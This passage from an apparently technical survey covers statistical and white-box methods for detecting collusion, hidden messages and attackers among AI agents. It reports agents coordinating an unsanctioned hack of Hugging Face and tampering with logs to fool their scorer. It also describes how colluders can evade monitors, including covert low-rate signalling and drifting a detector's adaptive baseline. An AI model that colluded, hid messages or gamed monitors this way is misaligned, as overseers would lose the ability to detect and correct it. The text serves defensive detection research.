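If an observer shuffles across all the questions, the honest copies' matches fall from 82% to 50%, and the observer may wrongly suspect them. If the observer shuffles only between runs of the same question, the honest copies stay at 82%, while the colluders fall from 100% to 82%. The colluders' drop comes from something the two copies share within a run besides the question. That could be a message between them, but it could also be a news feed that both read and the observer forgot to hold fixed.

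*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) instead proposes shuffling the agents' identities across the outcomes many times and measuring how many standard deviations the real arrangement is from the shuffled average. This works if honest agents are interchangeable. One example is a procurement platform where bidding agents from competing firms secretly agree who will win each contract. If five equal suppliers take turns, each wins a fifth of the contracts, as it would on average under fair competition. But if the winners were random, they would complete a full rotation and then repeat it in the same order only about once in 81,000 tries. Honest firms could also produce a rotation, because a supplier that has just won may have no capacity left for the next job, so a test that ignores capacity when shuffling would flag them.

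*Control runs* use the same agents and inputs but remove the means of coordinating. If the agents' actions match just as often without a private channel, the channel isn't what makes them match. Control runs fail if every copy of a model has the same backdoor, because the copies can act together without communicating and the attack will appear in the control runs too. Rose and colleagues wouldn't call this collusion, because their definition requires the members of a group to have communicated, directly or indirectly, before they all take a harmful action. An operator would still want to catch it, and would need a baseline from a different model or from a specification of what the agents should do.

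### Coordinated false reports

Many observers don't see an event directly, so they pool reports from agents. Suppose 100 sensors report whether a machine is overheating. An honest sensor raises an alarm 80% of the time if the machine is overheating and 20% of the time if it isn't. If all the sensors are honest, the observer can expect about 80 alarms or about 20, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

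If 30 of the sensors are attackers who know the machine's true state and always report the opposite, the observer can expect 56 alarms when the machine is overheating and 44 when it isn't. Each report then carries about 0.03 nats of evidence instead of 0.83. When attackers make up 37.5% of the sensors, half of all reports are alarms in either state, so adding more sensors in the same proportions doesn't help.

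The same calculation works for any kind of report. Let f be the attackers' share of the sensors, and let TV be the total variation distance between an honest sensor's reports in the two states. The honest sensors create a difference of (1 − f)TV between the two pooled distributions, and the attackers can cancel a difference of at most f. The reports therefore become useless when

f = TV / (1 + TV)

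| Honest alarm rate without and with overheating | TV | Share of attackers that makes reports useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% and 80% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| 45% and 55% | 0.1 | 9.1% |

The attackers need to coordinate because each sees only its own noisy reading. If they each reverse their own reading, they cancel the honest reports only when they control half the sensors. If they share readings first, they can work out the true state much more reliably. For example, a majority vote among nine sensors that are each right 80% of the time is right 98% of the time.

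These lower thresholds apply to an observer who sees only one round or doesn't track which sensor sent which report. Over many rounds, attackers who always give the same answer match every time, whereas two honest sensors match 68% of the time. An observer who knows that attackers are a minority can find and ignore this bloc. The attackers could add random errors to look honest, but they would then cancel less of the honest evidence. If they control half the sensors, they can imitate honest sensors observing a machine in the opposite state, which leaves the observer with two equally believable groups.

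Repeated lies also work on language-model agents. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had several adversaries tell a group scheduling meetings that the same agent was unavailable all week. In most of the network layouts tested, the other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries repeating it, though the schedule itself suffered less. When each adversary lied about a different agent, the lies spread less but did more damage to the schedule. Agents that treat each repetition as independent evidence make the same mistake as an observer who only counts alarms. In a separate test, checking claims before accepting them significantly reduced the spread of misinformation.

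### Hidden messages

Attackers have to communicate about anything they didn't agree on beforehand, and the observer may be able to read their messages. They can use steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks ordinary. In Cachin's model, as Ghanem summarises it, a hidden message is secure if the traffic that carries it is statistically close to innocent traffic. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, the earlier limits on detecting a single attacker apply directly to detecting hidden messages.

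In Ghanem's model of collusion, the colluders send as many hidden bits per round as they can while keeping this divergence below a limit. The observer uses control runs to set its alarm threshold so that the false alarm rate stays at 1% or 0.1%. The theory predicts a rate of hidden communication below which an observer without access to the agents' internals can't detect collusion better than chance. Ghanem labels the paper's experimental results as placeholders, so there are no measurements of that rate yet.

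Colluders may need to communicate very little. Naming one of five suppliers as the winner takes about 2.3 bits, agreeing to accept or reject a proposal takes one, and following a rotation fixed in advance takes none. The outcome is harder to hide because a group that wants a contract has to win it, so an observer who can't find the message may still be able to find out who benefits.

### Measuring who benefits

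Nakamura and colleagues built the Colosseum framework to look for collusion in agents' choices as well as their conversations. The agents share a task with a known score, such as allocating hospital resources, assigning software tickets or scheduling meetings. An agent's *regret* is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. If the outsiders could each have earned 0.4 more and the suspects only 0.1 more, the advantage is 0.3.

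A positive coalition advantage doesn't prove collusion, because some agents get better deals by luck or because of their role. The researchers therefore compared each system with control runs in which all the agents talked on one public channel. They then gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models they tested. A language model also rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and this score rose by at least one point for only two models. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose in 15 models, and the conversation score rose by at least one point in 15.

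Increases in 11 of the 19 models are weak evidence on their own. If the private channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues test the size of the increases separately. They acknowledge that the private channel gave the agents more room to communicate as well as secrecy, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

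Agents' conversations often didn't match their choices. Some agents planned to collude and then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without saying anything the judge found suspicious. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two measures was slightly negative, at −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. An observer who checks only the conversations or only the choices will therefore miss some collusion.

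Total performance can also hide collusion. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the overall score. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, the hospital's overall regret stayed normal and the coalition's own regret was low.

Colosseum can be used only when the auditor knows the score that the agents should maximise and which agents to suspect. Its tests cover single decisions rather than long projects, where the benefit of colluding might come much later. These conditions suit an audit in which the researchers choose the coalition. An operator looking for unknown colluders would have to test many groups, which would raise the chance of a false alarm.

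Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) is a black-box detector that examines the agents' text. Mohsin and Rahman say it combines tests on repeated runs with fixed groups and accumulates evidence across runs. According to Ghanem, it covers only attackers who adapt within a fixed family of hiding schemes, in environments where agents have no tools. Good results under those conditions wouldn't show that it can catch attackers who invent a new scheme or coordinate through tools.

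An observer who keeps checking the evidence as it accumulates gets many chances to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a standard solution. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and raises the alarm if the product reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that honest agents ever trigger this alarm is at most α. With the matching coins, each match doubles the product, so it passes 1,000 after ten matches. The guarantee holds only if the observer uses the correct baseline. If honest copies match 90% of the time and the observer assumes 50%, the product will soon trigger a false alarm.

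### Looking for collusion inside the agents

An observer with white-box access can look for collusion in the models' internal activations. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench to test such detectors. In its main test, committees of four language-model agents discuss 50 scenarios and vote between two options in each. In the colluding runs, two agents first use a private channel to plan how to push the group towards the worse option. The detector scores each agent with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell colluders' activations from honest agents'. It then combines the scores, for example by taking the highest, or by subtracting the average of the lowest two from the average of the highest two.

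Rose and colleagues mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four models they tested reached 1.00 on the committee scenarios. The best method for each model also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which two players exchanged hidden signals. Even with examples to learn from, a language model that read the conversations identified only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

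The probes did much worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaging code and slanting news. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs. The test had only 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. On the agents that approved each other's work without instructions to collude, the best AUROC was 0.73, and three of the five methods were no better than chance.

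Mohsin and Rahman tested whether probes like these detect the decision to collude or just the instruction. They ran 2,500 committee discussions, including some in which agents received the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided not to follow it. A probe trained by NARCBench's method couldn't tell the colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their rebuilt version of the detector by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, did little better, flagging 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

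The timing of the test also matters. After the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99. The rule doesn't examine how the votes came about, and it's useless before the vote, when an operator could still step in. The table shows how many of the 1,000 collusion attempts each method caught before the vote, with false alarms limited to 1%. The honest runs used for comparison include groups that coordinate privately for a good reason and groups under open pressure to cut costs, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing private talk or a shared cause.

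| Method | Attempts caught before the vote |
|---|---|
| Checking for votes for the colluders' option | 0% |
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| NARCBench probe | 7% |
| Trained text classifier (ModernBERT) | 18% |
| Language-model judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |

In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's chosen option before the vote. The text classifier and the judge both caught more than the best monitor that reads only public positions, which Mohsin and Rahman treat as an upper limit for monitors that read the conversation. The agents' wording must therefore contain clues beyond the positions they take.

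The 86% is less impressive than it looks. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC of the probe behind that figure fell from 1.00 to 0.61 for separating colluders from refusers. Some of the fall may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar inputs. The probe trained on free choices still had an AUROC of 0.73. Its training examples all came from agents with the same prompt, some of which had colluded and some refused, so it had to learn something about the decision.

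Even if a probe detects only that agents were told to collude, that might be useful for an operator to know. But it would be wrong to shut down every agent that received the instruction, since some may have refused. Probes can also work without an instruction to detect. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into the models' weights, probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although the probes may have partly detected other traces of that training.

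NARCBench's second scoring rule assumes exactly two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman use a *scan statistic* that works for groups of any size. For every possible group C, it compares the average score inside the group with the average score outside:

S(C) = (average inside − average outside) / √(1/|C| + 1/|others|)

Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The first agent alone gives S = 2.0, the first two give 3.1, and the first three give 2.2, so the observer suspects the first two. For any group size, the agents with the highest scores give the largest S, so the observer can sort the agents by score instead of checking every group.

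This rule finds groups whose members each look suspicious. It wouldn't find the two matching coins from outward behaviour, because each coin's score would be normal. One NARCBench method does use the joint trace, by measuring how similar the agents' activations are. It separated the colluding blackjack games from the honest ones perfectly. But two honest copies that read the same text will also have similar activations, so this method needs control runs with the same shared inputs.

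### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

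METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Greenblatt, one of the three, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, were involved between 7 and 13 July. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account of the investigation, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 of them joined the attack.

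OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so any message between them was something normal agents never do. An observer who recorded traffic between the sandboxes could have raised the alarm at the first message without understanding it, so statistical limits don't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. Even a perfect test only helps if someone records the right trace, checks it in time, and keeps the agents from altering it. Greenblatt reports that these agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored their work.

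About 58% of the agents took part, so a detector that compared each agent with the group's average behaviour would have used a baseline made up mostly of attackers. It might have scored the agents that stayed out as more unusual than those that joined. An observer would have needed a baseline from earlier runs without the message board, or a rule about what isolated agents may do.

Not every agent that learned of the attack joined it. A comment on the LessWrong post of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that suspected another agent of uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part. Like the agents that refused in Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, it had seen the plan. A detector that flags agents for exposure to the plan would have flagged it too, even though it was one of the few observers that could have warned someone before Hugging Face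 did.

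## Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows the baseline. An observer usually has to estimate it from recordings of agents it believes are normal. This *learned baseline* can be wrong because the sample is small, because the agents' work has changed since the recordings, or because some of the recorded agents were attackers.

Sampling error can matter a lot even for simple behaviour. Suppose an observer grades 100 answers from a normal agent that gets one in three wrong. About one time in five, the observer will count 29 or fewer wrong answers. If the observer takes 29% as the normal error rate and aims for a false alarm rate below 5% on the next 100 answers, it will flag any agent with 38 or more wrong answers, although the true error rate gives a threshold of 42. It will then flag about 19% of normal agents. Most detectors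 also have to learn how agents behave in many situations, with less data for each.

More recordings reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the task later changes, because they describe the old task. Contamination is harder to notice. If a share c of the recordings come from attackers, a detector that learned them perfectly would use as its baseline the mixture (1 − c)P + cQ, where P is the distribution of normal behaviour and Q is that of the attack. No trace can then be more than 1/c times as likely under the attack as under the baseline. If one recording in a hundred comes from an attacker, this ratio never exceeds 100, even for an action that normal agents never take.

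Some detectors cannot unlearn an attack that was recorded as normal behaviour. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for single language-model agents that learns the order in which an agent normally calls its tools. New recordings can add permitted relations between tools but never remove old ones. If the recordings include an attack, the detector will keep accepting that attack's order of calls, although a second check on whether the calls make sense together may still catch it.

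### From a trace to an alarm

Most of these detectors follow the same steps:

1. The observer records runs that it believes are normal.
2. It fits a model of normal behaviour, which may give the probability of every possible action in a given situation or just an average to compare with.
3. It scores each new action by how improbable the action is under the model, or how far it lies from the average.
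4. It combines an agent's scores over time.
5. It flags the agent if the combined score passes a threshold.

The observer can set the threshold using normal runs held out from the training data. With 100 such runs, a threshold just beyond the most unusual one gives a false alarm rate of about 1% on average, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 3% or more.

A detector that learns normal behaviour from data estimates only P, the probability of a trace under normal behaviour. It can't compute the likelihood ratio Q/P because the observer doesn't know how the attacker will behave, and so doesn't know Q, the trace's probability under attack. Such a detector can flag normal agents that produce improbable traces and miss attackers that produce probable ones. For example, if a normal agent gets a third of its answers wrong, its most probable sequence of nine answers is nine right ones.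 A detector that flags only improbable sequences would therefore never flag an agent that is always right, however many answers it gives.

### Robots that share out an area

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) presents a detector for robots that spread out to watch over an area. Every three seconds, each robot broadcasts its position. It then works out its *Voronoi cell*, the set of points closer to it than to any other robot, and moves towards the centre of that cell. The observer sees only the broadcast positions and the moves between them.

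The attacker wants one part of the area to itself, perhaps to stop the other robots from seeing what happens there. Normal robots keep their distance from one another, so the attacker can drive them away just by moving in. The researchers tested five strategies:

- A "brute force" attacker drives straight to its target.
- A "sneaky" attacker behaves normally until it is almost in its proper place, then creeps towards the target in small steps.
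- Two "Weibull" attackers, one more aggressive than the other, follow the normal rule but give extra weight to points near the target.
- A "spoofing" attacker drives straight to the target while broadcasting false, normal-looking positions, then starts telling the truth when it arrives.

A neural network first summarises a robot's surroundings, including its distances from the other robots and from the edges of the area. A second network, called a *normalizing flow*, then estimates how probable each move is in those surroundings. It learns to stretch and bend a simple distribution, such as a uniform one, into the shape of the data. Because the transformation is reversible, the network can trace any move back to its starting point in the simple distribution and calculate the move's probability density. Where the transformation doubles the size of a region, for example, the density halves.

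The researchers trained the network on 350 simulated tasks with only normal robots and compared three alarm rules.

The simplest rule flags a robot after one improbable move. If 5% of normal moves count as improbable and moves are independent, this rule flags 92% of normal robots within 50 moves. The second rule counts each robot's improbable moves and flags the robot if the count is too high under a binomial distribution. It works well against most attackers but misses the spoofing attacker, whose only improbable move is the jump from its last false position to its true one.

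The third rule averages the logarithm of the probability density over all of a robot's moves, so a single near-impossible move can outweigh many ordinary ones. In the researchers' validation runs, normal moves had an average log density of about 5.8. If one of 20 moves were a jump with a log density of −60 and the rest were normal, the average would fall to about 2.5.

With this third rule, the detector caught at least 80% of attackers of every type and flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. It worked almost as well on real robots, although it had learned only from simulations. The main exception was spoofing, because the small test area kept the jumps small. The hardware results are also less precise, because some strategies had as few as 29 runs. A measured rate of 80% in 29 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 90%.

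Because the detector averages over the whole run, an attacker it has flagged can escape detection by behaving normally afterwards. In one run, it correctly flagged an aggressive Weibull attacker, which then made enough normal moves to bring its average back above the threshold. Many of the attackers that escaped this way may have gained little. When Wenger and colleagues left out attackers that never reached their target, the detection rate for aggressive Weibull attackers rose from 88% to 96%.

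Another Weibull attacker started close enough to its target to hold it while moving much like a normal robot, and the detector didn't flag it. A better network might not have helped, because the total variation distance between this attacker's moves and normal ones may have been close to zero. A normal robot in the same place would have reported what it saw there, so the observer needs to check robots' reports as well as their positions.

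### Teammates trained by reinforcement learning

The robots' normal behaviour followed a known rule, which the detector could in principle have used directly, but agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such rule. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán had the agents in a team watch one another. The attacker controlled one agent's actions and tried to reduce the team's shared reward.

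Each agent has a network that predicts what every teammate will do next, based only on what the agent itself can see. It scores a teammate's action as

z = ln (predicted probability of the action taken / predicted probability of the likeliest action)

and flags the teammate if the average score falls below a threshold. If the network gives the likeliest action a probability of 60% and the teammate takes one with a probability of 6%, the score is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. If it gives five actions 20% each, every action scores 0, so an unpredictable situation provides no evidence. This happened at the start of a game of tag, where the agents' first moves were almost random and detection took longer.

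The researchers tested the detector on tag, two battles from the video game StarCraft II, and a game in which agents gather food together. The detector's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 against an attacker that tried only to do as much damage as possible. In one of the StarCraft battles, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average to detect the attacker, with almost no false alarms.

They also trained attackers that had access to the detector's predictions. These attackers were rewarded both for harming the team and for keeping their scores normal, with a weight balancing the two. In three of the four games, attackers that were harder to detect also did less damage. But in the food-gathering game, one attacker did as much damage as the most harmful one, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes.

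Kazari and colleagues suggest two explanations. Teammates may see too little of one another's surroundings to predict one another's actions, or the task may require such exact cooperation that a small change ruins it. A better predictor might help with the first problem, but the second is harder to fix because the attacker barely has to depart from the baseline to do damage.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the method to continuous actions, such as how hard to drive a motor. The network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the agent's actions. The score is minus half the squared distance between the action and the predicted mean, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. If the prediction is right and the action has d dimensions, a normal agent's score has mean −d/2 and variance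 d/2 in every situation, so the observer can judge scores against the same mean and variance throughout the run.

The detector combines the scores with a *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum. At each step, it adds the score's deviation from the normal mean, in standard deviations, to a running total and subtracts a small allowance. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. A normal agent's deviations average about zero, so the allowance tends to bring its total back down.

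For an action with four dimensions, normal scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41. An action two standard deviations from the prediction in every dimension scores −8, if the dimensions are uncorrelated. With an allowance of 0.5, this adds about 3.7 to the total. An agent that always takes exactly the predicted action scores 0, which adds 0.9 per step to a second total that tracks scores above the average. The detector can therefore flag an agent that behaves too predictably, which a test for improbable actions alone would miss.

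The detector identified the most damaging attack almost perfectly in each of the four simulated environments, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but their results don't fully support this. The table shows each attack's damage as a share of that caused by the most damaging attack in the same environment.

| Environment | Attack | Share of worst damage | AUROC |
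|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Random actions | 91% | 0.84 |
| Tag | Trained to evade the detector | 88% | 0.97 |
| World Comm | Random actions | 66% | 0.68 |
| World Comm | Trained to evade the detector | 69% | 0.91 |
| Multiwalker | Small changes to normal actions | 32% | 0.67 |
| Pistonball | Small changes to normal actions | 9% | 0.58 |

In World Comm, an attacker that acted at random did two-thirds as much damage as the most damaging attacker and was still hard to detect. In tag, a random attacker did slightly more damage than one of the attackers trained to evade the detector, and was also harder to detect. Training therefore did not find a better attack that required no knowledge of the detector.

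The random attacker was hard to detect partly because normal actions are varied. The detector recognises it by how the dimensions of an action relate to each other. When the researchers made the detector treat the dimensions as independent, its AUROC against random actions in tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53, almost the same as guessing.

In both tag and World Comm, an older version of the detector, which rounds actions into a few intervals, did better against random actions and small changes. It did worse in the other 16 of the 20 comparisons. An observer could run both versions and raise the thresholds slightly to keep false alarms down.

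### Reading the messages of language-model agents

Language-model agents can say the same thing in many ways, so detectors usually turn each message into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that represents its meaning. Graph-based detectors treat each agent as a point and each communication channel as a line between two points. A graph neural network then combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages.

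*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier detectors of this kind. G-Safeguard learns from examples that people have labelled as normal or attacked. It can do well against the kinds of attack in its training data but may not recognise others. BlindGuard needs no labelled attacks and looks for agents that differ from normal ones. Both block messages from the agents they flag.

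Pan and colleagues' own detector, XG-Guard, also examines individual words and parts of words, because an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a few words of an otherwise ordinary message. It averages the embeddings of all the agents in a conversation to find the "theme", then scores each agent by its distance from that theme. XG-Guard still has to learn useful embeddings from past conversations, but it compares each agent with the current group, so the theme changes when the task does.

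This method requires most of the group to be normal, which was not the case in the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose the agents' messages lie along a line, with three normal agents at 0 and four attackers at 1. The theme is the average, 0.57, so the normal agents are further from it than the attackers are.

XG-Guard learns by comparing each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of a different conversation. The mismatched pair stands in for an attack, so XG-Guard learns to notice agents that stray from the subject. An attacker that stays on the subject while arguing for a wrong answer looks quite different from these simulated attacks.

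XG-Guard can also miss an attacker because of how it combines its two scores. It multiplies the word-level score by the covariance between the word-level and whole-message scores, then adds the whole-message score. If the two sets of scores tend to disagree, the covariance is negative. With a covariance of −0.5, an agent with a word-level score of 2 and a whole-message score of 0 gets a total of −1, so its suspicious words make it look more normal. Weighting by the covariance protects against misleading word-level scores, but those scores are most useful when the whole-message score misses something.

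### Measuring internal activations

AcMAS, the white-box detector by Xu and colleagues, compares a model's last-layer activations at the end of each response with an average from normal behaviour. Because it scores each agent separately, it doesn't need a record of who messaged whom or when.

The researchers tested five attack scenarios. Two used misleading text written like ordinary queries, one with common-sense questions and one with mathematics problems. Another tampered with the output of agents' tools, and the last two planted false information in agents' memories. The researchers ran each scenario both with agents acting in rounds and with agents acting whenever their tasks were ready. Graph-based detectors have more difficulty when agents don't act in rounds, because messages may be missing or out of date when the detector combines them.

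The results use *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that really are attackers) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that catches every attacker but is wrong about half the agents it flags has an F1 of 0.67. The table gives averages over the five scenarios.

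| Detector | Timing | F1 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Rounds | 0.94 | 94% | 5% |
| G-Safeguard | Rounds | 0.71 | 80% | 23% |
| BlindGuard | Rounds | 0.56 | 61% | 33% |
| AcMAS | No rounds | 0.93 | 93% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | No rounds | 0.43 | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | No rounds | 0.33 | 39% | 55% |

Xu and colleagues summarise these results as 0.94 against 0.72 with rounds and 0.93 against 0.38 without them. The 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard's and BlindGuard's scores. The gap without rounds is 0.50 when measured against only G-Safeguard, the better of the two, rather than the 0.55 they report.

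AcMAS also kept its accuracy above 97% in systems of 8 to 80 agents and with four different language models. The result for system size is unsurprising, since the detector examines one agent at a time. The detector adds only about 0.2% to the time a model takes to respond. But it can't monitor agents whose models run on another company's servers unless that company provides the activations. Xu and colleagues argue that operators often run their most sensitive tasks on local models, where they can access the activations.

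### How far to trust the comparison

Xu and colleagues ran the competing detectors themselves, and some results suggest these detectors weren't at their best. Without rounds, G-Safeguard flagged normal agents almost as often as attackers, and BlindGuard flagged them more often. Even with rounds, G-Safeguard's F1 had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 in most scenarios, so it must have done very well in some runs and very badly in others.

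The clearest sign comes from TAM, a general method for finding unusual points in a graph. Without rounds, its AUROC was between 0.17 and 0.36, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its scores would have raised this to between 0.64 and 0.83, better than G-Safeguard in all five scenarios. An observer with labelled attacks would have noticed that the scores were reversed. Xu and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose AcMAS's threshold for raising an alarm, although AcMAS does not need them to build its average.

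F1 also depends on the share of attackers among the agents tested. The reported precision of about 95% for AcMAS fits its other error rates only if about half of those agents were attackers. The researchers say they varied this share from 0 to 40%, and averaging over runs may explain some of the difference.

It is unclear what AcMAS detects. In the published example of memory poisoning, the attackers have a different system prompt from the normal agents, which tells them to convince the others of their answer. The activations at the end of a response reflect all the text in the model's context, so the detector could separate the two groups by their prompts alone. The planted text is also not very subtle; for example, one passage says that Groundhog Day falls on 15 March in an alternate universe.

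The experiment by Mohsin and Rahman described earlier provides some independent evidence that AcMAS may mainly detect unusual instructions. Their rebuilt version of AcMAS flagged agents that refused a secret instruction to collude almost as often as agents that followed it. However, they tested a different kind of attack, and their rebuilt detector may not match the original. A more direct test would give some normal agents the attackers' prompt along with true information and count how many the detector flags.

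### When the task changes

Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the task changes. They built the average from 100 normal recordings of common-sense questions, then used it on two other scenarios, tool use and PoisonRAG (one of the memory-poisoning tests). They chose these scenarios because their normal activations were furthest from those in the first task. The table shows the false alarm rate as they added recordings from the new task.

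| Recordings added from the new task | Tool use | PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

When the task changed, the detector at first flagged every normal agent. For tool use, it still did so when half the recordings came from the new task, because the old recordings skewed the average. This contradicts the assumption, noted earlier, that an agent's high-level reasoning looks much the same across tasks. Xu and colleagues say that replacing the old average with a new one takes only 50 to 100 recordings. But the operator has to notice that the task has changed and be sure that the new recordings contain no attackers.

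When agents act in rounds, AcMAS updates its average after each one. The new average is 70% the old average and 30% the activations of agents it just judged normal. On one of the memory-poisoning tests, turning off these updates reduced F1 from 0.95 to 0.87. But the updates also give an attacker a way to shift the average. After ten rounds, less than 3% of it comes from the original recordings.

Suppose, as a simplified model, that activations lie along a line, normal agents all stay at one point, and attackers always stay just inside the detector's threshold. Each update moves the detector's average towards the attackers, so they can move a little further away. If 20% of the agents are attackers, they can eventually reach 1.25 times the threshold distance from the normal agents without triggering an alarm. At 40%, they can reach 1.67 times. At 50%, the average shifts so far that the normal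 agents are also at the threshold.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and an attacker that can't see its own score may struggle to stay just inside the threshold. Xu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They suggest admitting only activations that the detector judges normal, but AcMAS's update rule already does this, and the attackers in the simplified model pass that check every time. Keeping a fixed copy of the original average would limit how far attackers could move the average, but the operator would have to replace the copy whenever the task changed.

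## Balancing missed attackers against false alarms

An operator who runs a multi-agent system for months tests the same agents repeatedly, often hundreds at a time, and must respond to every alarm. The best threshold therefore depends on how long the system runs, how many agents it has, how many of them are attackers, and what happens to an agent after an alarm.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

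Most of the tests described so far collect a fixed number of observations and then decide. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, let the evidence determine when to stop. The observer keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, adding ln[Q(x)/P(x)] for each observation x, and then does one of three things:

- If the total is at least ln[(1 − β)/α], it raises the alarm.
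- If the total is at most ln[β/(1 − α)], it clears the agent.
- If the total is in between, it takes another observation.

If the observer wants both error rates to be at most 5%, the two thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94 nats. In the earlier example, where a normal agent gets a third of its answers wrong and an attacker gets two-thirds wrong, each wrong answer adds 0.69 nats and each right answer subtracts 0.69. The observer therefore stops when the numbers of wrong and right answers differ by five. Both error rates come to 3%, and the test takes 14 answers on average. A test with a fixed number of answers needs about 30 to reach the same error rates, because it continues even after it is clear whether the agent is an attacker.

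Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim of an illusory attack runs a sequential test like this on everything it has seen and done. Their attacker must therefore consider the victim's whole history when choosing what to show it next. The attacker doesn't know how many observations the victim will collect, so it limits the divergence in advance.

### Agents that turn into attackers

Wald's test assumes that an agent is either an attacker from the start or never one. But an agent with a backdoor may behave normally for 300 answers before something triggers it, and Wald's test would have cleared it long before then. If the observer had kept adding up the log-likelihood ratios, the total would be about −69 nats when the attack began, and the attacker could give about 300 more answers before the total returned to zero.

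The CUSUM rule, described earlier in the modified form that Kazari and colleagues used, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero. In its standard form, the total starts at zero and after n observations is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[Q(xₙ)/P(xₙ)])

The observer raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If an agent gives four right answers, then two wrong, one right and two wrong, the total stays at zero for the first four, so they don't offset the later wrong answers. Over the next five answers, the total goes to 0.69, 1.39, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.

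Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, contrast CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest observation. The Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, so it suits attacks that do all their harm in one action. In the example, though, a single answer never provides more than 0.69 nats of evidence. CUSUM accumulates evidence across observations, so it is better at catching attackers who give themselves away a little at a time.

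### How long detection takes

A rule that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the observer controls the average time between false alarms, T, instead of a single probability α. When T is large, the average delay between the start of an attack and the alarm follows the formula that Russo and Proutiere used for tampered commands:

delay ≈ ln(T) / D(Q‖P)

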